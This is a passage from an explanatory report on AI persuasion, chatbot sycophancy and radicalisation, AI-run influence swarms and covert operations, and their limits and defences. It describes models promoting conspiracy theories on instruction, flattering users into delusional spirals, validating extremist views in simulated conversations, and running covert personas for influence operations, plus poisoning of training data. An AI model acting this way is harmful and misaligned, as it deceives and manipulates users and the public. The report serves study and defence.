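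The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. But when the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, with almost 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling one model to make things up produced more false claims but no more persuasion. Models may produce false claims when a conversation calls for more facts than they have.

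People are poor at noticing when a persuader makes false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters and professional canvassers. Whether a persuader's claims were false had almost no bearing on whether participants felt that their partner had made things up. The models were more persuasive than the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Their advantage disappeared when the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

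Much of the effect fades within months. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with experts, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

Other experiments have found smaller effects, or no advantage over older methods. In a study by Hause Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025), conversations with a chatbot about election candidates moved American voters' preferences by nearly four points out of a hundred, according to PsyPost. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people, in which chatbots were about as persuasive as the kind of video campaigns already use. These chatbots typically wrote fewer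 than 300 words in a whole conversation, while the models that beat the debaters wrote almost 300 words per reply. If the volume of claims drives persuasion, that difference could explain much of the gap.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Chatbots first looked like a way to reduce conspiracy belief. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that talking to a chatbot lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about 20% on average, and that the effect was still there two months later. This was surprising because psychologists had often thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and so resisted evidence. Costello, Rabb and colleagues have since applied the method to theories about events that are still developing (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, 2026).

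Chatbots can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. Fact-checking in the first three experiments classified 91% of the theories as false. The table shows how much belief changed on a scale from 0 to 100.

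| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, then, a chatbot could create about as much conspiracy belief as it could remove. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made little difference. OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 was the exception among the models tested. When instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, it mostly argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14 points. This suggests that a company can build a capable model that will not promote conspiracy theories, but that most had not done so.

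Arguments against conspiracy theories had some advantages that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. Participants also wrote a social media post before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory cut the share of people who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by less than nine points, whichever model made them. People may be too embarrassed to publicly defend a theory that they are willing to consider.

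Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate helped, but the model still raised people's belief in conspiracy theories, even though fewer than 6% of its claims were plainly false. It selected true facts that sounded suspicious and left out the context that explained them, so a fact-checker going line by line would find little to correct.

The experiment's participants started near the middle of the scale, so it did not test whether a chatbot could convert firm sceptics or strengthen the views of committed believers. For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected the false claims straight away, so they could not measure how long the new beliefs would have lasted. In every case, someone had also told the model to mislead. With ordinary chatbots, the more likely danger is that the user supplies the theory and the chatbot agrees.

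### How agreement becomes a loop

Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, meaning that a chatbot agrees with or flatters its user at the expense of accuracy. Training that rewards a model for pleasing people can produce it by accident. OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-4o in 2025 after complaints that it validated harmful beliefs. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, cites an analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot responded affirmatively ten times as often as critically.

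A chatbot could strengthen a user's vague suspicion over repeated exchanges. The user mentions the suspicion, and the chatbot agrees and adds detail. The user comes back with a more definite version, which the chatbot again accepts. If it remembers earlier conversations, it can start the next one from the stronger version instead of the original suspicion. A lonely user may also come to rely on it emotionally and spend less time with friends who would have told him he was wrong.

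Careful reasoning is not enough protection, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, a mathematical study. An ideal Bayesian is someone who updates beliefs on new evidence exactly as probability theory requires. An invented example shows how even such a person could go wrong. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that officials covered up the cause of a fire, which is odds of 1 to 4. Ten true facts bear on the question. Three are each twice as likely if there was a cover-up, and seven are each half as likely. The chatbot mentions only the three that fit his suspicion:

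odds after three facts = (1 to 4) × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 4, a probability of 67%

odds after all ten facts = (8 to 4) ÷ 2⁷ = 1 to 64, a probability of about 1.5%

The chatbot stated nothing false and the user did the sums correctly, but he wrongly treated the three facts as a fair sample. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) therefore concludes that reducing the number of invented facts would not solve the problem. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic could still spiral, and a chatbot that used only facts misled them more than one that made things up. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents another mathematical model, with a threshold beyond which flattery strengthens the user's original belief. In this model, strong and authentic evidence from outside can reverse the process. Isolation is dangerous because it cuts the user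 off from friends, family and newspapers, which can provide such evidence.

Real conversations contain the flattery that these models assume. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, for instance by calling an idea worth billions. The logs came from people who had experienced delusional spirals, so the figure does not measure how chatbots treat users in general. The logs also cannot show whether the flattery caused the delusions or was a response to them.

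Warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them seems to make it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested short notices explaining that models can have motives beyond accuracy. One version also told participants which side the AI had instructions to argue for. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found that disclosing the intent to persuade weakened persuasion. By contrast, in Chen and colleagues' experiment it made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as a human. Readers apparently need to know the chatbot's motive, not just that it is a machine. Even then, the protection is partial. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in Lin's experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their views.

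### Conversations with simulated extremists

The ISD study, published in July 2026, tested how chatbots respond to people who are already moving towards extremism. Two analysts posed as users in separate conversations with ten systems about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. For each subject they played a curious newcomer, a convinced believer and someone thinking about acting on his beliefs. They held 180 conversations of ten prompts each and scored all 1,800 replies from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk). A score of 4 meant that the reply clearly validated harmful beliefs or hostility.

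| System | Average score | Replies scoring 4 or more, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini | 1.9 | 14 |
| Llama, through Meta AI | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude | 1.1 | 0 |

Arya, which belongs to Gab, a social network popular with the far right, often added extremist ideas that the analyst had not asked for. Among the nine mainstream systems, one reply in 30 was high-risk, or one for every three conversations, although Nomi and Gemini produced two-thirds of these replies. Even Grok, which had posted antisemitic material on X in 2025, mostly challenged the analysts.

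Nomi, Replika and Character.ai are companion chatbots, designed to act as a friend or partner. They scored 2.0 on average, while the mainstream general-purpose chatbots scored 1.5. Nomi's score rose by 1.5 points over the course of a conversation, and it sometimes rejected an extremist claim at first but adopted it by the end. However, Dukić and colleagues gave the companion characters traits such as "judgement-free", "edgy" and "loyal". These choices may explain some of the gap, though real users can choose such personalities too.

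The mainstream systems did not become more careful as the danger grew. Their average score was 1.8 with the newcomer, 1.6 with the convinced believer and 1.7 with the person thinking of acting. High-risk replies more often validated a conspiracy theory than incited violence directly. *Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* reports a more alarming result from a smaller simulation on a single companion platform, where 28% of the interactions reached explicit violence without the chatbot actively discouraging it.

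All these numbers are based on what chatbots wrote to people who were only pretending, so nobody's beliefs changed. A reply that scores 4 might push a real user further or strike him as ridiculous, and the scores don't measure which. The tests do show that a determined user can find a chatbot that agrees with him, and that getting Arya to agree takes hardly any effort.

### From belief to violence

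A team that includes psychologists in Copenhagen has proposed a model of how the whole process might work. Their paper, *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, combines older theories of radicalisation with research on AI and divides the path into four stages. The University of Copenhagen's *Artificial intelligence may accelerate the path to radicalisation* (2026) summarises them:

1. Exposure: algorithms show a person extreme content, often without the person looking for it.
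2. Reinforcement: repetition and personalisation strengthen the new attitudes.
3. Group integration: online communities, or AI-generated "peers", give a sense of belonging.
4. Violent acts: in rare cases the process ends in violence.

Chatbots could contribute to reinforcement by agreeing with users, and to group integration by taking the place of comrades. Milan Obaidi, one of the psychologists, says that AI does not create radicalisation from nothing but amplifies known mechanisms in people already at risk, such as those who are isolated or feel wronged. The model is a synthesis of existing research, not a test of it, and the evidence for it is uneven. The ISD results fit the reinforcement stage, but there is only weak evidence that ranking algorithms lead ordinary viewers to extreme content. The model also doesn't estimate how many people move from one stage to the next, which is needed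 to judge the scale of the risk.

The closest experimental evidence on whether chatbots can move people to act comes from petitions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with a model made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 12.8 points in another. The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. If the same were true of extremism, a chatbot would be more dangerous when talking to someone who already sympathises with violence than to a newcomer. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk of prison, so these results are weak evidence about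 whether a chatbot could lead anyone to attack people.

The evidence that chatbots radicalise people consists only of individual cases. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion called Sarai in the preceding weeks, and that the chatbot encouraged him. Dukić and colleagues describe the chatbot's role as validation and say that it did not explicitly advocate terrorism. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, quotes a warning from Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the British government, that chatbots could radicalise a "shoal of susceptible loners".

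Joel Gavalas sued Google in March 2026 over the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. He alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini guided Jonathan on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident", as part of a series of delusions that ended when he killed himself (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026). Google replied that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times (Bloomberg Government, *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*). The company also said that it designed Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm. It has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose AI model cannot be the basis of such a claim and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech applies (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case*, 2026).

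Even if every allegation is true, the case fits the definition of radicalisation poorly. The suit describes an "imagined war" and a private delusion, not a political doctrine. Another suit, against OpenAI and Microsoft, alleges that ChatGPT intensified a man's delusions before a murder-suicide (Fortune, 2026). It also concerns delusion more than politics. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, and some of them would become violent whatever the chatbots wrote. A few cases can show that someone used a chatbot before becoming violent, and sometimes that the chatbot encouraged them, but not how often the violence would not have happened without it.

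### A rough estimate for a whole country

Some invented numbers show how reach, effect and decay combine. Suppose a country has 50 million adults and someone uses a chatbot to promote a conspiracy theory. A conversation moves belief by 12 points, and 15% of that is left after ten months, which is close to what Hackenburg and his colleagues found for political opinions. The average shift across the country is:

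average shift = share of adults reached × shift per conversation × share of the shift that lasts

| Invented campaign | Adults reached | Average shift at once | Average shift after ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements invite strangers to chat | 1% (500,000) | 0.12 points | 0.018 points |
| The owner of a popular assistant gives it a bias | 50% (25 million) | 6 points | 0.9 points |

A campaign's reach matters more here than its chatbot's persuasiveness. A campaign that doubled its chatbot's persuasiveness but still reached only 1% of adults would shift the national average by a quarter of a point. Repetition could matter too. Suppose everyone reached had a new conversation each month, each conversation shifted them by 12 points, and 40% of each shift survived until the next. If the effects add up, the total would level off at 12 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 20 points just after each conversation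 and 8 points just before the next. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions researchers still have to test.

Average belief does not show how many people would accept violence, so that number needs a separate guess. If one in 100,000 of the people reached came to accept political violence, the advertisements would radicalise five people and the biased assistant 250. No experiment supports that rate or any other. Two hundred and fifty violent people could do terrible harm, but it would fall short of any threshold for a global catastrophe unless they acquired exceptionally destructive weapons or set off a much larger conflict.

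### Real users and rival chatbots

The estimate for the advertisements may well be too high, because it assumes that real users respond like experimental participants, who are volunteers paid for their attention. When Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering a dollar for a conversation with a chatbot, 8,253 people saw it and only 73 wrote more than one message. They also asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would carry over to the real world, and the median answer was 14%. The same reduction would shrink a 12-point effect to less than two points. That may be too large a reduction for chatbots, since a person who chooses to start a conversation is probably more interested than one who sits through an advertisement.

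People outside experiments also choose what they discuss. The *Science* study assigned each participant an issue, but most chatbot users never ask whether the moon landing was real. This makes mass conversion less likely. It is less reassuring about the few people already drawn to a conspiracy theory, because they will bring it up themselves and can pick a chatbot, such as Arya, that will agree. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Frequent use may build some resistance, or these users may have been more sceptical to begin with.

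If both sides of a dispute have equally persuasive chatbots, their effects could cancel out, provided people hear both sides. For conspiracy theories, debunking might even have the larger effect, since it produced more very large changes of mind than promoting the theories did, and had much more effect on what people were willing to post. But if people hear only their own side, chatbots could drive the two groups further apart. Suppose left-wing voters rate a policy at 40 and right-wing voters rate it at 60, and each group talks only to a chatbot that takes its side. If each chatbot moves its group by 12 points, the ratings become 28 and 72. The average of the two groups is still 50, but the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 44.

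## AI swarms and covert subversion

Unlike a chatbot, which people know is a machine, an AI on social media can pose as a neighbour or a retired soldier. Hundreds of such accounts can seem to agree with one another, and a government or a paying client could use them for subversion. By late 2026, companies and governments had documented many covert operations that used AI. Most reached few real people, and nobody has shown that any of them changed an election result. These operations were mostly simpler than the swarms that researchers fear, so their failures are only partial evidence about what a swarm could do.

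### From botnets to swarms

A botnet is a set of automated accounts that repeat or boost messages according to a script. Platforms can often catch one because its accounts copy each other's text and post at the same times. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm by five properties. Its agents keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people respond, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms. A thousand such agents could hold a thousand different conversations that all favor the same view, rather than posting the same slogan as a botnet might.

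Using AI to write posts is not the same as running a swarm. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes someone in Kenya who had the company's model, Claude, write political tweets in batches of 50 and make them look like spontaneous public comment. The operator had already decided what the tweets would argue. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a study of the risks in Africa, uses a four-level scale to separate such cases from swarms.

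| Level | What the AI does | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted content | Writes, translates or rewords messages | People choose the messages and run the accounts |
| 2. Coordinated synthetic personas | Helps many accounts keep distinct identities and post related content | People direct most of the campaign |
| 3. Adaptive multi-agent campaigns | Changes messages or targets according to the response, and coordinates the accounts | People supervise less |
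| 4. Goal-revising swarms | Also changes the campaign's intermediate goals and redistributes tasks | People may do little after the start |

The fourth level is speculative, and Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. They expect hybrid operations to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and trusted accounts and AI supplying volume and translation.

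A few operations have some features of the higher levels. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial group had used Claude to run about 100 personas on Facebook and X. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, and the group cared more about keeping its accounts going than about making posts go viral, according to The Hacker News (2025). Claude also made tactical decisions about how the accounts engaged with others, which Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes as the most significant part of the case.

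Anthropic's 2026 report describes how people linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, shared an AI agent with long-term memory files. They had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then talk to his contacts in his style. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise this. The operation was not a swarm in the full sense, because it still had managers and a committee that approved its output.

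GoLaxy, a Chinese company, seems to have had similar ambitions. Goldstein and Benson made its leaked files public in *The GoLaxy Documents*. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the company created personas that could adapt their messages to particular audiences. But GoLaxy concedes in the files that creating convincing accounts in bulk without platforms noticing remains a bottleneck, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). GoLaxy has denied providing technical support for activities in Hong Kong and Taiwan (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025).

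### How a false majority can become a real one

The persuasion experiments with chatbots measured the effect of arguments. A swarm can also influence people without a good argument, by changing how common a view seems. People treat their peers' opinions as evidence and as a guide to what they can safely say.

Suppose 100 real people post in a town's online forum, and 20 of them say that the losing side should ignore an election result. Another 15 privately agree, but will say so only if at least 40% of the accounts they see agree. A further 15 will say so only at 50%. Without outside interference, the share who say it stays at 20%. Then 40 fake accounts join and say the same thing.

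| Stage | Real people in favour | Fake accounts in favour | Visible support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fake accounts | 20 | 0 | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| The fake accounts join | 20 | 40 | 60 of 140 (43%) |
| The first 15 speak up | 35 | 40 | 75 of 140 (54%) |
| The next 15 speak up | 50 | 40 | 90 of 140 (64%) |
| The platform deletes the fakes | 50 | 0 | 50 of 100 (50%) |

After the platform removes the fake accounts, visible support stays at 50%, which is enough for all 30 new speakers to continue. They speak openly because they now think more people share their view of the election, which has not changed. Some might go on to act, for instance by joining a protest they now expect to be large. If these 30 people had not already agreed in private, visible support would have fallen back to 20% as soon as the fake accounts were gone.

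An experiment that Schroeder and colleagues cite gives some support to the idea of a tipping point. In 2018 Damon Centola and his co-authors reported that a committed minority of about a quarter could overturn a convention in a small online group. But the convention was only a name for a face in a photograph, and players earned money by matching each other's answers. They therefore gained by switching once enough others had, whereas someone who publicly rejects an election may lose friends or a job.

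A false majority also damages group judgement. A crowd can outperform an expert when its members form their opinions independently, because their errors tend to cancel out. The 40 fake accounts in the forum all post one operator's opinion, but a reader would count it as 40 independent opinions.

### Which of the predicted harms have happened

Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms of swarms as possibilities, particularly where platforms reward engagement over authenticity. The central harm is fabricated consensus, which people have already tried to create. A platform aimed at Malaysian voters, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Its operators could set how many artificial views each target received. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account, but nobody measured whether Malaysians came to think he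 was more popular.

Swarms could also give each community its own version of events, making it harder for communities to agree. A French advertising agency has tried a crude form of this, using Claude to rewrite the same news stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. There is no evidence that this drove the audiences further apart.

The contamination of AI training data has gone further. Companies train language models on text from the web, so an operation can publish material for the software that collects this text rather than for human readers. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit, and Schroeder and colleagues concluded that it was probably aimed mainly at AI systems. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite research that found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data and showed that further training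 on this material made open models more favourable to China's institutions and leaders. The material came from ordinary state media rather than a swarm, and how much it shifts the opinions of a model's users remains unknown.

Coordinated harassment has the best evidence of harm, although people carried out much of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an account linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose user asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations". The reports implied that the operations involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and described dissidents who posted less or gave up entirely after being harassed. OpenAI could not confirm all of this, but found that X had restricted one target's account, as the user had claimed. Such a campaign can succeed even if only its victim sees it.

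The gravest prediction is that AI swarms could gradually spread doubt about courts and electoral commissions until people accept "emergency" measures such as a postponed election. No documented AI operation has done this. Even exposing an operation could add to the distrust, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may dismiss real ones as bots.

### What covert operations have achieved

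Investigators often rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category 1 (content that stays in one community on one platform) to Category 6 (campaigns that provoke a policy response or calls for violence). The table includes two more cases, from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

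| Operation | Output | Category | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaigns about US data centres and tariffs | Comments and cartoons on X | 1 | OpenAI |
| French agency's fake news network | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | 2 | Anthropic |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | 2 | Anthropic |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 | Anthropic |
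| Russian promotion of a supposed think tank | Posts on five platforms | Low 3 | OpenAI |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts on an established radio station | 4 | Anthropic |

Publishing a lot of content did not guarantee a large audience. The French agency's thousands of articles drew little response, while the Russian operation in the Central African Republic had a radio station with its own listeners. Anthropic also found that most content across its nine cases attracted little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest reach came through state media. In an earlier network linked to China, OpenAI noticed that the only replies to a post often came from the operators' other accounts.

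A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven tweets with one prompt, and six X accounts each posted one. The most popular got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the size of an account's following probably affected reach more than the AI's writing did.

The Breakout Scale measures how far content spreads, not its effect on people. One operation in Argentina reached the low end of Category 4 because regional news sites published some of its articles, although its typical Facebook posts got fewer than ten reactions. Official findings have similar limits. In July 2024 the US Justice Department said it had disrupted a Russian operation with nearly 1,000 AI-assisted accounts, many of them posing as Americans (Rappler's *US Justice Department says it disrupted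 Russian social media influence operation*). Prosecutors traced the operation to a Russian organisation staffed by intelligence officers, but that does not show whether any reader believed the posts.

The best evidence on attitudes predates generative AI. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, which found that one percent of users saw 70% of the campaign's content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. This is strong evidence against mass persuasion by the campaign, but weaker evidence on whether it achieved the agency's other aim of spreading general distrust.

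Threat reports probably give a skewed picture of AI operations. Anthropic often banned the operators before they had built an audience, and it cannot see what happens to content after Claude produces it. Groups that run open models on their own computers are harder for any AI company to detect, and the most successful covert operation may still be undiscovered. The low reach of detected operations is therefore weaker evidence about AI operations in general than low reach in a random sample would be.

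### The 2026 US elections

Fake accounts were common in online discussion before the November 2026 U.S. midterms. Cyabra, a company that sells social media monitoring, examined about 274,000 posts on six races in five states and judged that roughly one in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity. It also judged that bots wrote a quarter of the replies to Georgia's candidates for governor. Yet real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), and there was no evidence of changed votes. The replies in Georgia may deserve more attention than their view counts suggest, because voters and journalists may judge public opinion by the replies to a candidate.

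Some individual fakes did reach large audiences. In October a new X account posted two fabricated videos about a Democratic candidate for the Senate. Researchers attributed them to Storm-1516, their name for a group of Russian operators. A network of 15 suspected bots shared the post immediately, and about twelve hours later three established accounts with large followings helped one of the videos spread by sharing it. One video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours (KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026)).

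Some domestic content was also hard to classify as either covert influence or spam. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* reports that journalists found at least 304 TikTok accounts of this kind. An advertising entrepreneur estimated the cost at one to three dollars a post, and some posts had more than half a million views. TikTok said it saw no sign of covert influence, only spammers seeking engagement. Campaigns and their allies also used AI openly. The Wesleyan Media Project counted 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026). By comparison, the most ambitious covert project that Rybar's user proposed, for interference in Africa, had an annual budget of up to $600,000.

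### Does demand limit misinformation?

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that most people see little misinformation and the minority who want it can already find plenty, so more supply does little unless it creates more demand. Attention is also limited, so someone who reads 200 posts a day will not read 400 because the number of posts online has doubled. Better fakes add little, since crude ones already satisfy people who want to believe them. In a later essay, Simon and Altay reviewed the 2024 elections and again found the alarm excessive.

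The documented operations' failures and their choice of subjects both fit this argument well. The Chinese campaign about data centres drew on existing worries about electricity bills, and Darren Linvill, who tracks propaganda at Clemson University, told KPBS that Storm-1516 attaches itself to stories already circulating among Americans. Daniel Trielli, a media scholar, said in WLRN's *Midterm elections likely to see increased effects of misinformation, reduced security* (2025) that AI-made disinformation would be less of a problem if people were not so ready to believe it. But demand can change, because a country that becomes more divided may want more stories about the other side's crimes, and AI can then supply them cheaply.

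Those who worry about swarms reply that a persistent agent competes for attention differently from a mass of posts, because it can join a group whose members already read and answer one another. Few people look for false stories, but almost everyone wants to know what their friends and neighbours think. The activist's contacts in Iran paid attention because they thought they knew him, not because a post had gone viral. Some operations also need to reach only a few people, such as a dissident the operators want to silence or an officer who receives a false report during a military crisis.

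Online operations can also reach people who never go online. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, which limits a swarm's direct audience. But those users include journalists, politicians and religious leaders. When one of them repeats a claim on the radio, listeners don't see the clues that might have shown it was fake, and an online correction may never reach them. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues describe a government-organised "media army" and paid influencers who already coordinate messages in Ethiopia, so AI could strengthen an existing network there.

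This reply identifies a real gap in the sceptics' evidence, because the failure of mass posting to find readers does not show whether long-term infiltration would work. The threat from such infiltration is still mostly hypothetical. Chatbots can change the opinions of paid study participants, but no published field study has followed a group that a swarm had joined. GoLaxy's trouble creating convincing accounts suggests that the main obstacle may be gaining people's trust, which the ability to produce text cheaply does not guarantee.

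### Defences and their limits

Detection systems can look for signs that accounts are secretly coordinating, without judging whether their posts are true. This spares platforms from ruling on political disputes, but genuine protest movements also coordinate and post in bursts. Examining the text may not help much. *How GenAI makes foreign influence campaigns on social media even worse*, a 2024 Fast Company article by an Indiana University researcher, reports that the best detectors of AI writing could not tell AI-run accounts from human ones in real conditions.

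Even an accurate detector would wrongly flag many real users, because real accounts far outnumber fake ones. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 100,000 belong to swarms. A detector that catches 90% of the swarm accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90,000 swarm accounts and 999,000 real ones, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts would be real. A stricter test would flag fewer real users but miss more of the swarm. Platforms have also cut back the integrity teams that review doubtful cases (Lawfare).

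Proof of personhood would limit the number of fake accounts by requiring each user to show that a distinct human stands behind the account, ideally with cryptography that hides their name. An operator would then need a thousand people to run a thousand personas. But millions of internet users have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Anonymity also protects dissidents. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite opponents of Egypt's government who used accounts without personal details to avoid reprisals, and therefore recommend letting verified users post under pseudonyms. Proof of personhood also wouldn't prevent operations such as Storm-1516 from paying real influencers.

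Platforms could also make manipulation less profitable by ignoring fake engagement when they rank posts or pay creators. But fake accounts inflate the activity figures that help sell advertising, which gives platforms a reason to hesitate. Governments could require audits, but they might use the same powers against their critics. Labelled AI agents could correct false claims, but governments might also use these against critics, and large numbers of them could drown out the people they were meant to protect.

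Refusals by AI models are only a partial barrier to covert campaigns. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but the user later returned with a report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI found that the resulting posts had very few views.

Schroeder and colleagues propose independent monitoring by an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would pool evidence and publish verified reports. Sharing information already helps, as Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI and the one in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators. An observatory would depend on platforms for data and on governments to act on its findings. To settle the dispute about demand, it would also need to survey members of targeted groups before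 and after an operation, which would mean finding the operation early and letting it continue during the study.

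## From division to mass violence

The direct argument's second premise is that shifts in belief or hostility produce violence or make institutions fail. There is good evidence that hateful media can cause attacks on minorities, at least where many people already dislike them. But mass killing has nearly always also needed a government or an army. Experiments that made Americans dislike their political opponents less have also done little to change what political conduct they would accept.

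### Facebook and the attacks on the Rohingya

Critics of social media cite Myanmar more often than any other case. Nearly nine in ten people in Myanmar are Buddhist, while the Rohingya, who come from Rakhine State in the west, are mostly Muslim. The government persecuted them for decades before Facebook arrived. From the 1960s the military government tied citizenship to membership of official "national races", which left most Rohingya stateless. Large expulsions followed in the 1970s and 1990s, and those who remained needed permission to marry or to travel between villages.

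The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2018) traces how the violence grew. The mission's staff interviewed 875 victims and witnesses, mostly outside Myanmar because the government never answered their requests to visit.

| Date | Events | Toll |
|---|---|---|
| June and October 2012 | Violence between Rakhine Buddhists and Rohingya after a months-long hate campaign; security forces joined in or stood by | 192 dead by the government's count, probably too low; over 140,000 displaced |
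| October 2016 | Rohingya militants killed nine police officers; the army answered with "clearance operations" | 87,000 fled to Bangladesh |
| From 25 August 2017 | Militants attacked an army base and up to 30 outposts, killing 12; the army attacked hundreds of villages | About 10,000 dead or more; nearly 725,000 fled within a year |

The death toll is uncertain. The mission considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative, and its chair, Marzuki Darusman, later told the Human Rights Council that at least 10,000 people had died, according to UN Geneva (2018). Soldiers also raped women and girls on a massive scale, and at least 392 villages burned wholly or in part. The refugees made up more than 80% of the Rohingya who had lived in northern Rakhine.

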